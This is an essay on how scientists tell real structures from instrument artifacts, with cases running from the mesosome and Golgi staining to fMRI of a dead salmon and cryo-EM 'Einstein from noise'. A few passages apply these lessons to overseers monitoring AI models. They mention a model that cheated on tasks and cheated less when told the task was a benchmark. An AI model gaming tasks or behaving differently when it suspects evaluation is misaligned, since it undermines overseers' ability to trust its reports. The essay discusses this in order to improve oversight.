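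So the sceptics were wrong about the structure, though their complaint about the stain was fair. In the 1960s another microscopist adapted Golgi's metal staining for the electron microscope and found that it marked only one side of the stack, so Golgi had seen only part of the structure. Thirty years later, Farquhar and Palade reported that the chemical reason for this selective staining was still unknown. The same stain also helped to mislead Golgi into thinking that nerve cells joined up into one continuous net. Mazzarello and colleagues attribute this illusion to fibres of different cells overlapping in the image. Electron micrographs later showed gaps of about 20 millionths of a millimetre between the cells. Anyone who trusted or distrusted the stain in general would have got one of these two questions wrong.

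Palade faced the same problem with one of his own discoveries, and he called it "the perennial and arduous question of artifact versus reality". He had found small dark granules, now known as ribosomes, which build proteins. But he had found them in cells preserved with osmium, which was known to leave deposits that look like granules. *Ribosomes or the particles of Palade* recounts that he confirmed them using aldehydes, preservatives that leave far fewer deposits. The aldehyde-treated cells looked poorly preserved, but they had the granules in the expected numbers and places. Biochemists also isolated particles of about the same size from unpreserved cells.

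### The mesosome

In 1953 George Chapman and James Hillier described "peripheral bodies" in electron micrographs of sliced bacteria. In 1960 Philip Fitz-James found a membranous body in the middle of a *Bacillus* cell and named it the mesosome. It looked like a pouch where the cell's outer membrane had folded inward, often with more membrane packed inside.

Biologists soon proposed functions for the mesosome. Animal and plant cells release energy in mitochondria, which bacteria lack, and Woutera van Iterson in Amsterdam supposed that mesosomes did this in bacteria. Others were looking for what separates a bacterium's two copies of its DNA before it divides. François Jacob and colleagues proposed in 1963 that each copy is attached to the membrane, which pulls the copies apart as it grows. Antoinette Ryter cut *Bacillus subtilis* into serial slices and saw mesosomes touching the DNA. In her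 model, the mesosome attached the DNA to the membrane and split in two to separate the copies. Nanninga (2023), who tells this history in *Molecular Cytology of 'Little Animals'*, was working in van Iterson's laboratory at the time. Jacob's model required something to hold the DNA to the membrane, so the model and the pictures made each other more believable.

The inside of an electron microscope is a vacuum, so a microscopist had to remove all the water from a bacterium before taking one of those pictures. The first step was to fix the cells, which means treating them with a chemical that kills them and holds their parts in place. The usual fixative was osmium tetroxide, which is especially good at holding fats, and therefore membranes. A solvent then drew out the water, and a liquid resin soaked into the cells and set hard. After a machine with a very sharp knife cut the block into slices,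 the microscopist added salts of lead or uranium, because heavy atoms scatter electrons and make the structures stand out. In 1958 Ryter, Edward Kellenberger and colleagues published a version of the fixing and embedding steps that gave reproducible images, and it became so common that people called it R-K fixation. Sharing a recipe let laboratories compare their results, but it also meant they would all repeat any mistake in it.

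Around 1967 Nanninga began to study *Bacillus subtilis* by freeze-fracturing, which did not need a fixative. The experimenter freezes living cells, breaks them open in a vacuum and sends metal vapour onto the broken surface from an angle. The metal forms a thin cast with shadows behind every bump. The experimenter then cleans the cells off the cast and looks at it in the microscope. Yeast cells frozen this way could grow again after thawing, which suggests that freezing had not badly disturbed them.

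The inventors of the method first thought that the break ran along the surfaces of a membrane, while Daniel Branton argued that it split the membrane down the middle. To find out, Nanninga made casts of both halves of the same broken cells. To match each bacterium across the two sets of pictures, he printed each set at about ten square metres, laid the prints on the library floor and walked over them. The casts showed that Branton was right. This mattered because microscopists could conclude little from a structure's absence from a cast unless they knew what the break would have exposed.

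Nanninga saw no mesosomes in unfixed cells that had been frozen and fractured. Mesosomes did appear in cells treated with osmium before being frozen and fractured in the same way. This second result showed that freeze-fracturing can reveal mesosomes, so the technique couldn't explain why the unfixed cells had none.

Mesosomes might still be real but so delicate that freezing destroys them unless a fixative has toughened them first. The comparison of the two batches can't exclude this, because it shows that osmium makes the difference but not which batch is closer to the living cell. The recovery of frozen yeast counts against it, though yeast is a different organism from *Bacillus*. Experiments on the fixatives provided stronger evidence. Manuel Silva and colleagues varied the chemical treatment and tracked the effect on the membranes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's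 *Experiment in Biology*, several experiments found that the fixatives directly damaged membranes.

Results from frozen cells also varied. Some experimenters added glycerol before freezing to limit damage from ice, and in one species this greatly increased the number of mesosomes in cells that had never been exposed to osmium, especially if the cells were chilled. Freezing, like staining, was therefore not a single method, and the result depended on how the cells had been treated beforehand. In 1968 Nanninga was still publishing on the *Structural Features of Mesosomes* in frozen cells, but by 1969 he was raising the possibility that mesosomes were artifacts.

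Nanninga remembers colleagues reacting with disbelief at conferences and "sometimes outspoken hostility". He ended his 1971 paper by saying that "some care is needed" in interpreting chemically fixed mesosomes, which he now says understated his opinion. A colleague's memoir, *The Bacterial Nucleoid*, describes how van Iterson, in the same laboratory, went on seeing mesosomes in contact with DNA while Nanninga doubted that mesosomes existed. The question stayed open until the early 1980s, when microscopists learned to freeze cells too fast for the water in them to form crystals. In 1983 Jacques Dubochet and colleagues sliced bacteria frozen in this way and examined the still-frozen slices without fixative, resin or stain. They saw no mesosomes. By the middle of the decade, about thirty years after Chapman and Hillier's pictures, most microbiologists had stopped believing that mesosomes were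 real.

Similar membranes still appear in sick bacteria. *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont* reports that mesosome-like folds often appeared in *Bacillus subtilis* treated with diaphorin, a toxin from a bacterium that lives inside an insect, but were not conspicuous in untreated cells. The paper accepts that mesosomes are artifacts of fixation, but interprets these folds as a sign that the toxin has altered the membrane. An artifact can therefore carry information about a specimen, although microscopists in the 1960s were wrong to take mesosomes for an organ of the healthy cell.

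### Repeating and varying

Reproducibility was an unreliable test of whether a structure was real. Golgi's network was real but very hard to reproduce, while the mesosome was an artifact that was easy to reproduce. Repeating a procedure can reproduce an artifact because its cause, such as an uncorrected lens or a bath of osmium, is still present. Failure to repeat a result is a fair reason for doubt, as Cajal thought, but the stain may be unreliable even when the structure is real.

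In all three cases, microscopists made progress by changing how they prepared or imaged the specimen. The globules disappeared under a better lens, and mesosomes disappeared when they left out osmium, while the Golgi apparatus still appeared in thin sections. Palade's aldehyde-treated cells looked worse than his osmium-treated ones, but they were useful because aldehyde and osmium leave different deposits. An overseer who runs a natural language autoencoder on the same activation ten times and reads "a reward-model scoring example" each time may be seeing the same artifact repeatedly, as a laboratory might if it repeated R-K fixation ten times.

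Kondo and Hipkaeo list some criteria that electron microscopists use to recognise a real structure. It should appear consistently across preparations and cell types, and it should be physically possible. Regular patterns also count in its favour. Kondo and Hipkaeo even suggest, quoting Keats, that beauty may be the ultimate criterion. Checking for consistency would have exposed the mesosome as an artifact once someone tried a sufficiently different preparation. Judging by beauty would not have exposed it, because a sharp picture shows that the microscope has resolved what is in the slice, and osmium had created the mesosome in the cell before anyone cut the slice.

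### What reasoning did the work?

Nicolas Rasmussen started a philosophical debate about the mesosome in 1993 by using it to argue against robustness, the idea that a result deserves belief when methods that would not share the same errors agree on it. According to Culp's summary of his case in *Defending Robustness* (1994), electron microscopists had prepared bacteria by a variety of techniques for fifteen years and taken the pictures as evidence for mesosomes, but then decided that the techniques had produced the mesosomes. In Rasmussen's view, robustness had not helped them to "decide reliably between conflicting observations".

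Rasmussen also saw circular reasoning of the kind that the sociologist Harry Collins calls the experimenter's regress. Scientists trust a result because it comes from a good instrument, but they judge the instrument good because it gives the right result. A believer in mesosomes would conclude that freeze-fracturing misses real structures, while a sceptic would conclude that osmium creates false ones. Both would be judging the method by its result, and no fixed rule of method breaks this circle. In *Picture Control*, a later book on electron microscopy, Rasmussen argues that scientific facts are settled only when researchers agree on standard methods of inquiry.

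Sylvia Culp replied that the microscopists had followed the evidence. They believed mesosomes were real while the more robust body of data supported that view, and changed their minds as data from independent methods built up against it. On this account, the long delay doesn't count against them, because the balance of evidence took a long time to shift. But the account needs a way to compare two bodies of evidence that each come from several methods, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody has found a measure of how robust a body of evidence is. A simple count of methods might well have favoured the mesosome for some years.

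Culp could answer that a dozen preparations with osmium in them should count as one. This seems right, but someone first has to know to look for osmium. Preparations share many steps. Sliced cells and freeze-fractured cells both went through a vacuum, for instance, and the vacuum turned out not to produce the artifact. Only experiments like Nanninga's, which changed one step and kept the rest, could show which shared step did.

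In *Mesosomes*, Robert Hudson (1999) argues that microbiologists used "reliable process reasoning", meaning that they trusted a picture as far as they had reason to think the process behind it was faithful. They believed in mesosomes while they thought the standard preparation was reliable and stopped when they learned what it did to membranes. Hudson adds that if they had relied on robustness, they would never have believed in mesosomes, because the evidence conflicted.

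This fits the experiments better than Culp's account, but microbiologists in 1960 also thought they were relying on a reliable process. Advice to trust reliable processes would have helped them only if it included a way to find out which processes are reliable. Hudson's book *Seeing Things* (2014) comes closer to providing this with what he calls targeted testing. When the evidence leaves several hypotheses open, a scientist looks for independent evidence about one of the methods. Nanninga's experiment on bacteria that were fixed and then frozen looks like a good example, since he was testing the osmium fixative as much as the mesosomes.

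Hudson also claims that a scientist with one method more reliable than the others can ignore the rest. The critical review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives a counterexample from medicine. Suppose one small randomised trial finds that a drug lowers the risk of death by 2%, while ten large studies of a kind many people consider less reliable find that it raises the risk by 1%. It would be rash to ignore the ten studies. The reviewer concludes that robustness is useful but fallible, as the mesosome shows. The evidence supports this modest conclusion. Although agreement between methods misled people about mesosomes, the agreement between Golgi's stain and the thin sections led them to the truth.

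Rasmussen's circle can be broken in at least one place. Microscopists don't need to know whether mesosomes exist to see that they appear with osmium and not without it. That finding doesn't establish which picture is true to life, but it gives both sides something to investigate next, and they can study how fixatives damage membranes without assuming anything about mesosomes. Rasmussen is most persuasive on why this took so long. In 1965 a careful microbiologist had a standard recipe, clear pictures that other laboratories could reproduce, and a theory of what the structure did. The alternative was a new technique whose experts disagreed about what it showed.

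## Which checks separate a signal from an artifact?

Nanninga could make mesosomes appear and disappear because he had a technique that left out the osmium. Observers without such a technique need other checks and a clear idea of what they are checking for.

### Error or result?

The anthropologist Talia Dan-Cohen, who had been doing fieldwork in a synthetic biology laboratory at Princeton, looked for a definition of "artifact" and found that philosophers of science had no standard one. WashU's *One researcher's artifact is another's result* describes how two researchers in that laboratory spent months trying to convince reviewers that their main finding was real. They had made something new out of biological parts but couldn't say exactly how. When a reviewer called it an artifact, they replied that the reviewer didn't understand what an artifact was.

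Dan-Cohen and the philosopher Carl Craver define an artifact in two parts, the first of which is causal. An instrument should connect the thing under study to its output through a regular chain of causes, and an artifact appears when what Craver calls "a deviant causal process" disrupts that chain. *Avoiding artefacts* (Crease 2022) gives familiar examples, such as a blotch on a slide that might be a cell, or light reflected off a telescope's support that could be mistaken for a new object in the sky.

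The second part is pragmatic, because the right chain depends on what the researcher wants to learn. *Distinguishing scientific results from experimental artifacts* (Moore, 2022) reports their example of kidney stones, which produce sparkles on an ultrasound screen. Nothing in the kidney sparkles, so the sparkles are artifacts for an anatomist, but they are a result for someone looking for stones because they show that something is scattering the sound in a distinctive way.

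Once a researcher has settled on a question, whether a feature is an artifact is a matter of fact, not taste. It depends on whether the feature came about in a way that bears on the answer. Not knowing the mechanism behind a feature doesn't make it an artifact. The Princeton researchers could be right that their creation worked even if they couldn't explain it, as long as the effect came from the creation and not from their equipment.

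The natural language autoencoder's phrase about the dependent user, "a reward-model scoring example", can likewise be an error or a result. If the tool was only responding to test-like material in the conversation, the phrase misleads about what the model recognised but is still good evidence that such material was there.

### Known cases and the shrunken grid

Allan Franklin, a physicist who turned to the history and philosophy of experiments, has collected the arguments that experimenters use to defend their results. *Experiment in Physics* (1998), his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry with Slobodan Perović, describes them as strategies, not rules. Physicists use as many as they conveniently can, and no combination guarantees that a result is correct.

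The simplest strategy is to test the instrument on a case where the answer is already known. Hydrogen gives off light at precisely known wavelengths, called the Balmer series, and a new spectrometer that measures those wavelengths incorrectly isn't working. Experimenters can also look for an artifact that ought to be there. Chemists measuring how organic molecules absorb infrared light sometimes had to mix their sample into an oil paste. The oil's spectrum should then appear on top of the sample's, and if it doesn't, something is probably wrong with the measurement.

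People can also learn what an instrument's artifacts look like by using it on known objects. A plain glass tube under a light microscope shows different false edges when the microscopist lowers the lens that concentrates the light, turns up the lamp or changes to another kind of microscope. Someone who knows where the glass begins and ends can learn to discount these false edges.

Hacking based a philosophical argument on one such object, the tiny metal grid that microscopists use to find their place on a specimen. Its maker draws a large grid in pen and ink, with a letter at the corner of each square, then shrinks it photographically and deposits metal in the same pattern. The finished grid is barely visible to the naked eye, but almost any microscope shows the original letters. Hacking says he knows that this image is true "because we made the grid to be just that way". Anyone who doubts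 it has to suppose that a dozen unrelated physical processes all turn something that isn't a grid into the same picture of one, which he thinks would take a demon like the one Descartes imagined.

Van Fraassen replied that the argument is circular. Hacking trusts the microscope because he believes that shrinking preserved the letters, but part of the evidence that it preserved them is that they appear under the microscope. Kusch (2015), in *Microscopes and the Theory-Ladenness of Experience in Bas van Fraassen’s Recent Work*, thinks this reply succeeds but admits that it has left most readers unmoved. Those readers have some reason to resist it. The maker could stop shrinking while the letters were still large enough to read by eye and confirm that nothing had gone wrong so far. If the later stages scrambled the letters, every kind of microscope would have to exactly reverse the scrambling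 for them to appear intact. So the argument is circular, but a false belief about the shrinking or the microscopes would be very hard to sustain.

The grid has a more practical limit. It is made of metal, and nobody soaks it in fixative or draws the water out of it. The electron microscopes that showed mesosomes would still have shown the grid accurately. A known case tests only the steps it goes through, and only for objects more or less like it.

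Experimenters can also lose a real signal by adjusting an instrument until it gives the known answer. The physicist Giacomo Morpurgo was looking for free quarks, particles that would carry one or two thirds of an electron's charge. At first his apparatus measured charges of every size, although experiments since Robert Millikan's, early in the twentieth century, had found only whole multiples of the electron's charge. Morpurgo moved two metal plates further apart, got whole multiples, and reported finding no fractional charges. Andrew Pickering, who writes on the sociology of physics, describes this as adjusting the apparatus and the theory until they fitted each other. Franklin answers that the apparatus had failed a basic check, so Morpurgo had no reason to trust it until he fixed it.

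Franklin is right about the first readings. But someone who keeps adjusting an instrument until it shows only whole charges might make it miss a real fractional one, and Morpurgo had no particle with a known fractional charge to test it with. Another physicist, William Fairbank, later reported finding fractional charges. He and Morpurgo couldn't both have been right, and measuring whole charges correctly couldn't show which of them was.

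### Interfering, and finding a comparison

Franklin draws on Hacking when he discusses intervention. If an injected cell changes shape as the experimenter expected, the change supports both the observation and the belief that the microscope is working. It also rules out any artifact that would look the same whatever was on the slide, such as a scratch on the lens.

Intervention is less reliable for showing what the experimenter has changed. Staining is a standard example of an intervention, and a part that turns blue does contain something that takes up the dye. But fixing a bacterium in osmium is also an intervention, and it created the mesosome. A predicted change can also happen for a reason the experimenter hasn't thought of.

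Mikhalevich, in *Intervention and Experiment*, argues that good evidence doesn't require intervention, and that an intervention can spoil the property it is meant to measure. Her main example is the physician John Snow's study of cholera in nineteenth-century London. When Snow mapped the affected households, the pattern followed the water supply. In one investigation he traced it to a common well, and in another to a company whose water was contaminated upstream. Which water a house received didn't depend on its residents' class, so the city in effect already had two comparable groups. If Snow had sent contaminated water to randomly chosen households, he would have learned the same thing, but people would have died from the experiment.

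Mikhalevich thinks control is what matters, meaning that the groups differ in the suspected cause and in nothing else that could explain the result. She thinks the advantages of intervention are practical, which seems right, but they are large. Snow had to find his comparison, whereas someone who can intervene can make one and repeat it.

Overseers can usually intervene, but designing a good control is harder. When peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated less. The line also made the prompt longer and added the word "benchmark" to it. Testing a neutral line of similar length would help show whether the model was responding to the information or just to an extra line.

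### Blank samples

An instrument can get every known case right and still detect things that aren't there. To catch this, experimenters test it on a negative control, a sample known to lack what they are looking for. A sound instrument should detect nothing in it.

Physicists often can't get an empty sample, so they estimate the background, which is how much of their signal would appear even without the effect they're looking for. In the 1970s, some physicists were looking for weak neutral currents, a way for neutrinos to interact with matter. They had promising events, but stray neutrons could produce similar ones. According to the historian Peter Galison, their case depended on showing that neutrons couldn't account for all the events.

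An instrument that can't detect anything will also pass a negative control. One of the neutral-current experiments originally recorded an event only if it included a muon, a heavier relative of the electron. Neutral currents don't produce the required muon, so the experiment would have missed them however many there were. The physicists changed the design after others stressed to them how much the search mattered. Finding nothing in a blank is reassuring only if the same instrument, with the same settings, detects the signal when it is present.

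Testing a method on a handful of blanks proves little. A method that wrongly reports a signal in 14% of blanks still has about a one in twenty chance of making no mistakes on twenty of them. False signals also become more likely as people look in more places. Particle physicists in the 1960s searched for new particles by looking for bumps in graphs. By their informal standard, a bump counted if chance would produce one that large at a given point only 0.27% of the time. At ten thousand points, that standard lets through about 27 false bumps. After someone pointed out how many graphs physicists were plotting each year, they moved to a limit of 0.0064%, which would let through fewer than one. An overseer whose tool reads every token of thousands of transcripts has the same problem, and a few alarming phrases may reflect only the tool's ordinary error rate.

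### Dots in the same places

Hacking took his example of independent methods from his first experience in a laboratory. A low-powered electron microscope shows small dots in blood platelets. Biologists call them dense bodies, which means only that they show up under the electron microscope without stain. Some guessed that the dots had an important role in the blood, but Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that the microscope was producing them.

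The test used slices of platelet mounted on one of the lettered grids. After taking electron micrographs, the experimenter chose specimens in which the dots formed a striking arrangement, added a fluorescent stain and looked again with a fluorescence microscope, which images the light from the stain. The letters showed that both pictures were of the same part of the same cell, and the dots were in the same places. Skaer knew within five minutes of looking at the finished pictures that he had been wrong.

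Passing electrons through a slice and making a dye glow are processes with almost nothing in common. Hacking says it would be "a preposterous coincidence" if both kept producing identical arrangements of dots that weren't in the cell. He adds that nobody in a laboratory spells this argument out. People there are convinced by looking at the two pictures, even if they have no idea what the dots are.

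Kusch gives two replies by van Fraassen. The first is that microscopists may have adjusted one microscope until it agreed with the other. That is a danger in general, but it is unlikely here because Skaer expected the pictures to disagree. The second is that similar mechanisms acting on the same object would give similar images, whether or not they showed its structure accurately. This reply still allows that something in the slice causes the dots, which is all Skaer needed to know.

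The agreement between the two microscopes is not enough to show that the dots were in the living platelet. Both microscopes imaged the same slices, so any damage from the slicing would have appeared in both. Hacking also mentions in passing that dense bodies don't show up under every technique. He grants that agreement is not conclusive. People who see black patches in the same spot on a hot road from several angles conclude that they are puddles and not a mirage, and are occasionally wrong.

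### What agreement is worth

A hypothetical example shows how much one positive result should count. Suppose 1,000 candidate structures each have a 10% chance of being real, so about 100 are real and 900 are not. A method shows a structure 90% of the time if it is real and 20% of the time if it isn't. Tests on known cases would supply the first rate, and negative controls the second. The method would then show about 90 of the real structures and 180 of the others. A third of those 270 are real, so a single positive result raises the chance that a structure is real from 10% to 33%.

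A second method with the same error rates, which makes its mistakes independently of the first, would show 81 of the real structures among those 270 and 36 of the others. A structure that both methods show therefore has a 69% chance of being real. If a third independent method with the same error rates also shows it, the chance rises to 91%.

If the second method has exactly the same cause of error as the first, it shows the same 270 structures again. The observer learns nothing from it, and the chance stays at 33%. If the methods share the cause only in part, and the second repeats 60% of the first's false positives instead of 20%, the chance rises to just 43%.

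Skaer's evidence was much stronger than two positive results, because an arrangement of dots is hard to match by accident. If the second method would reproduce a false arrangement only one time in a thousand, the chance that the arrangement is real rises from 33% to 99.8%. Agreement on a detailed and unexpected pattern can be stronger evidence than agreement among many methods that each answer yes or no.

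Khalili writes that a result is "hardly questionable" when several independent ways of detecting something support it, and cites the physicist Jean Perrin's case for atoms, which drew on thirteen kinds of evidence. With the rates above, agreement among thirteen independent methods would put the odds that a structure is real at about 34 million to one. But if there is a 1% chance that all thirteen share a fault that makes them show the structure whether or not it is there, the chance that it is real drops to about 74%, which is lower than for three methods that are certainly independent. Thirteen independent methods that each miss one real structure in ten would all detect a real structure only about a quarter of the time, so perfect agreement hints that something is making them agree. Perrin's case was stronger because his methods agreed on a number, and a shared fault would have had to produce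 the same wrong number every time. Overseers who consult several AI models can't assume that the models' errors are independent, though researchers can measure how far they overlap.

Methods may also disagree. If the first method shows a structure and an equally good, independent one doesn't, the chance that the structure is real falls to about 6%, lower than before either method was used. Scientists rarely know the error rates that well, so each side can blame the other's method. In *Persistent Evidential Discordance*, Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros (2024) point out that conflicting findings can lead to discoveries but also give scientists rational grounds to keep disagreeing. They consider persistent conflict especially difficult to deal with. More data from the same two methods may not resolve it.

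### How well must anyone understand the instrument?

Franklin also counts a well-tested theory of the instrument as a reason to trust it, as with electron microscopes and radio telescopes. People can use such a theory to predict distortions and correct for them. Hacking thinks theory of this kind matters less than philosophers suppose. His example, which he heard from Heinz Post, is the field emission microscope, whose pictures seemed to confirm August Kekulé's 1865 proposal that certain molecules contain rings of carbon atoms. Its users first thought the pictures showed the molecules' shadows. They later learned that the images came from diffraction, but trusted them just as much.

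Galileo knew little about how his telescope worked or whether it was reliable. In *Confirmation and Artefact Asymmetry*, Thebault and Okasha (2026) use his case to argue against the common assumption that observations are evidence only if the apparatus is calibrated and understood. Franklin argues that Galileo's results themselves gave reason to trust them. A poor telescope might well produce spurious spots of light near Jupiter, but it is very unlikely to produce spots that seem to go into eclipse and that obey Kepler's third law, which relates the size of an orbit to the time it takes.

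This kind of argument works only if the instrument could hardly have produced the pattern by accident. A language model can produce a coherent story about almost anything, so the coherence of its reports is weaker evidence for an overseer than the orbits were for Galileo.

Even a correct theory of an instrument describes it as its builders intended, so it leaves out faults in the actual device. In 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Boyd notes in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* that the physicists revised their interpretation after someone found a disconnected cable.

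To catch such faults, experimenters list whatever else could have produced the result and try to rule out each item, which Franklin calls the Sherlock Holmes strategy. His example is a claim that the Voyager spacecraft had picked up electric discharges from Saturn's rings. The scientists argued that faulty data transmission, lightning, dust and the planet's surroundings couldn't explain the signals. Both Voyagers had recorded the signals, which confirmed that they were real but not where they came from. But later work traced them to lightning storms in Saturn's atmosphere, and the Cassini spacecraft photographed the flashes.

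People also tend to stop looking for errors once they like the answer. Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas stopped looking when their measurement of a magnetic property of the electron matched the value they had predicted. Other physicists repeated the measurement many times because it was important, and settled on a different value.

### The experimenters' regress

Harry Collins doubts that any such check can settle an argument at the frontier of research. Scientists there judge a result by whether the detector is good, but they judge the detector by whether it gives the correct result, which nobody yet knows. Rasmussen found this regress in the mesosome dispute.

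Collins's main case is the search for gravitational waves, which are ripples in space. From the late 1960s, the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting them. He set large metal bars far apart and looked for moments when both were disturbed at once. Six other experiments found nothing. Collins argues that these didn't count as true repetitions of Weber's experiment, so a supporter could always say that the others had built worse detectors. No one could test a detector on a known gravitational wave, either. In Collins's view, physicists escaped the circle by negotiation, and careers and other interests settled the question because the evidence couldn't.

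Franklin replies that Weber's critics had much better evidence. They fed sound pulses of known energy into their detectors and detected them. Neither Weber nor the critics could detect such pulses using Weber's method of analysis. The critics exchanged data and computer programs to check one another's work. In case their own analysis was hiding the waves, they also ran Weber's on their data, and they searched for longer pulses than they had expected, but still found nothing. Weber had admitted to a programming error that created false coincidences.

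Weber's method had also failed an accidental negative control. He had reported coincidences between two detectors whose data were recorded four hours apart. A gravitational wave moves at the speed of light and crosses the Earth in less than a twentieth of a second, so no wave could have caused them.

Collins objects that a sound pulse is only a stand-in for a gravitational wave. This is fair, since a detector might register one and miss the other. But Boyd argues that calibrating with a different signal isn't circular, because physicists can establish a pulse's energy without first deciding whether anyone has detected gravitational waves. They do rely on earlier procedures, whose assumptions they adopt provisionally and may have to revise. Those assumptions leave room for doubt about the detector, but they don't create the circular reasoning that Collins's regress requires. The failure with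 the mismatched data is even harder for Collins to explain away, because it involved no stand-in signal. Franklin concludes that physicists made a reasoned judgement against Weber without a formal rule for making it.

Boyd discusses a much older dispute of the same form. In the 1660s Robert Boyle and Christiaan Huygens each had an air pump for removing the air from a glass vessel. Huygens found that a column of water purged of air stayed up inside the vessel when the pump should have made it fall. He took this as a sign that his pump was good. Boyle, who had not seen the effect, thought the pump leaked and suggested that Huygens use a gauge to measure how much air was left. In 1663 Huygens travelled to London, where Robert Hooke produced the effect with an English pump. Boyle saw it but still wasn't satisfied, because that pump had no gauge either. He suspected that enough air remained to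 hold up three or four feet of water. Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer, in their history of the dispute, treat it as a case where people had to rely on social convention to decide what counted as a working pump.

A gauge would have helped, because it measures the remaining air even if people disagree about what the water should do. In 2015 Michael Nauenberg published a comparison of the experiments, made with a modern pump. He estimated that the seventeenth-century pumps had left more than 0.15 of an atmosphere in the vessel, enough to support about five feet of water.

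## What changes when an image is computed or learned?

Boyle and Huygens argued over a column of water that both could see. With many modern instruments, users have nothing to look at until a computer has turned the measurements into an image, and the same measurements often fit more than one image.

### Two pixels and one measurement

Suppose an image has only two pixels and the instrument measures only their sum, which is 10. The pair (5, 5) fits this measurement, and so does (9, 1) or, if brightness can't be negative, any other pair of non-negative numbers that adds up to 10. Repeating the measurement would make the total more certain, but it wouldn't show how to divide it between the pixels. To get an image, someone has to add an assumption that didn't come from the measurement, called a prior.

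A prior that favours smooth images gives (5, 5). One that favours a few bright points on a dark background gives (10, 0) or (0, 10), so another rule is needed to choose between them. A neural network trained on thousands of scenes in which the left pixel was about nine times as bright as the right would give (9, 1). Checking these answers against the data can't show which is right, because each pair adds up to 10.

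The difference between (9, 1) and (5, 5) is (4, −4), which adds up to zero, so the instrument can't detect it. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) studies details of this kind in real images, and uses "hallucination" to mean a detail that looks realistic but is wrong. A method that answers (9, 1) whenever it receives a 10 is right when the truth is (9, 1), but adds a false contrast when the truth is (5, 5). Always answering (5, 5) avoids false contrasts but erases every real one. The paper proves more generally that a method can transfer a false detail into an image only if the detail is almost invisible to the instrument, and that a method that recovers such details too accurately in some scenes will add them falsely in others. When the instrument reads 10, the only answer sure to be right is the whole range from (0, 10) to (10, 0), which would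 be of little use to a doctor reading a scan.

### Activity in a dead fish

A computer also produces the coloured patches on a brain scan, but it does so by sorting measurements rather than filling gaps between them. In functional MRI, a scanner divides the head into small boxes called voxels and repeatedly measures a signal in each that depends on oxygen in the blood. Software then tests whether each voxel's signal differs between doing a task and resting, and colours the voxels that pass.

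Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, scanned a salmon that "was not alive at the time of scanning". They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. The software tested 8,064 voxels, using a threshold that a voxel would pass by chance one time in a thousand. Sixteen passed, including a cluster inside the brain cavity.

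About eight voxels should pass that threshold by chance alone. Sixteen isn't very surprising, because neighbouring voxels tend to pass together. The software had blurred the data, as is usual, and blurring spreads a random fluctuation over neighbouring voxels, so false positives form patches that look like brain regions. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at much looser settings.

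In a full paper that followed, Bennett and colleagues surveyed how often researchers in their field made a correction. Of 260 studies of this kind that the journal *NeuroImage* published in 2008, 193 had made one. At one conference session, only 9 of 42 researchers had. Many of the others relied on a strict threshold and a minimum patch size, but a simulation had already shown that one such combination finds patches in random noise almost every time. Nobody knows how many of the uncorrected findings were false. A stricter test also misses more real activity, and Bennett and colleagues suspect that this is why some researchers avoided correction. The salmon study won an Ig Nobel Prize, and according to the Scientific American blog post *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, it changed how people think about these corrections.

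The scanner worked correctly. The fish was a negative control for the whole process from scanner to picture, and it exposed a fault in a statistical step that viewers of the picture don't see. Researchers now run a similar control on tools for interpreting AI by applying them to networks filled with random numbers.

### A portrait made of noise

A cryo-electron microscope photographs molecules frozen in a thin layer of ice. A strong beam would destroy the molecules, so the beam has to be weak, which leaves each picture mostly noise. Software collects many thousands of pictures, shifts and turns each one until it lines up with a reference image, and averages them to cancel out the noise and leave an image of the molecule.

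*Blob-ology and biology of cryo-EM*, an interview with the microscopist Helen Saibil, reprints a 2009 demonstration that averaged 1,000 images of pure noise, using a photograph of Albert Einstein as the reference. The average was a blurred Einstein rather than the even grey one would expect from pictures that contained no molecule.

A strip of four pixels shows why. The reference is (1, 0, 0, 0), with one bright pixel on the left, and each picture is four random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The software slides each picture along, wrapping it round at the ends, to wherever it best matches the reference. The best match always puts the picture's largest number under the bright pixel. After thousands of pictures, the first pixel of the average is therefore the typical value of the largest of four random numbers, about 1.03, and the other three pixels average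 about −0.34. The average has a bright pixel on the left against a darker background, like the reference. Without the sliding, all four values would have shrunk towards zero.

Alignment put each picture in the position where it happened to resemble the reference most, and averaging removed everything else, so the average showed the reference even though no single picture contained it. The same thing happens with a portrait, but each noise picture resembles the face only very slightly, even in its best position, so the software must average many pictures before the resemblance shows.

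*Einstein from Noise* (Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory, 2024) proves why the average of the noise pictures looks like Einstein without being an exact copy of the portrait. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a strength and a phase (the position of its crests). The phases largely determine where the edges and contours are. As the number of noise pictures grows, the phases of the average approach those of the portrait, and their mean squared error shrinks in inverse proportion to that number. The strengths needn't match. Collecting more noise therefore makes the face clearer, whereas in most experiments more data exposes a fluke.

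Biologists have had a dispute about this. Vaccine designers badly wanted the structure of the protein on the surface of HIV, and in 2013 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published one. Critics asked whether the pictures contained the protein at all, and one of them, Richard Henderson, warned of "Einstein from noise". According to Balanov and colleagues, the main question was whether the data held biological information or only noise. *Reply to Subramaniam, van Heel, and Henderson* (2013) defended the structure. More pictures of the same kind, aligned in the same way, could not have settled the argument.

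A different method was more useful. Later in 2013, researchers solved structures of the HIV protein independently by cryo-electron microscopy and by X-ray crystallography, according to *HIV Envelope Trimer*, a page from the American microscopy centre NRAMM. Crystallographers work from how a crystal scatters X-rays, so they don't have to align thousands of faint pictures. Biologists then had much better-supported structures, although these couldn't show what the disputed pictures had contained.

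In *High-resolution noise substitution to measure overfitting and validate resolution* (2013), Chen, McMullan, Henderson and colleagues offer a check that a laboratory can run on its own data. A microscopist replaces the fine detail in every picture with noise and repeats the whole calculation. Any fine detail in the new result must have come from the processing.

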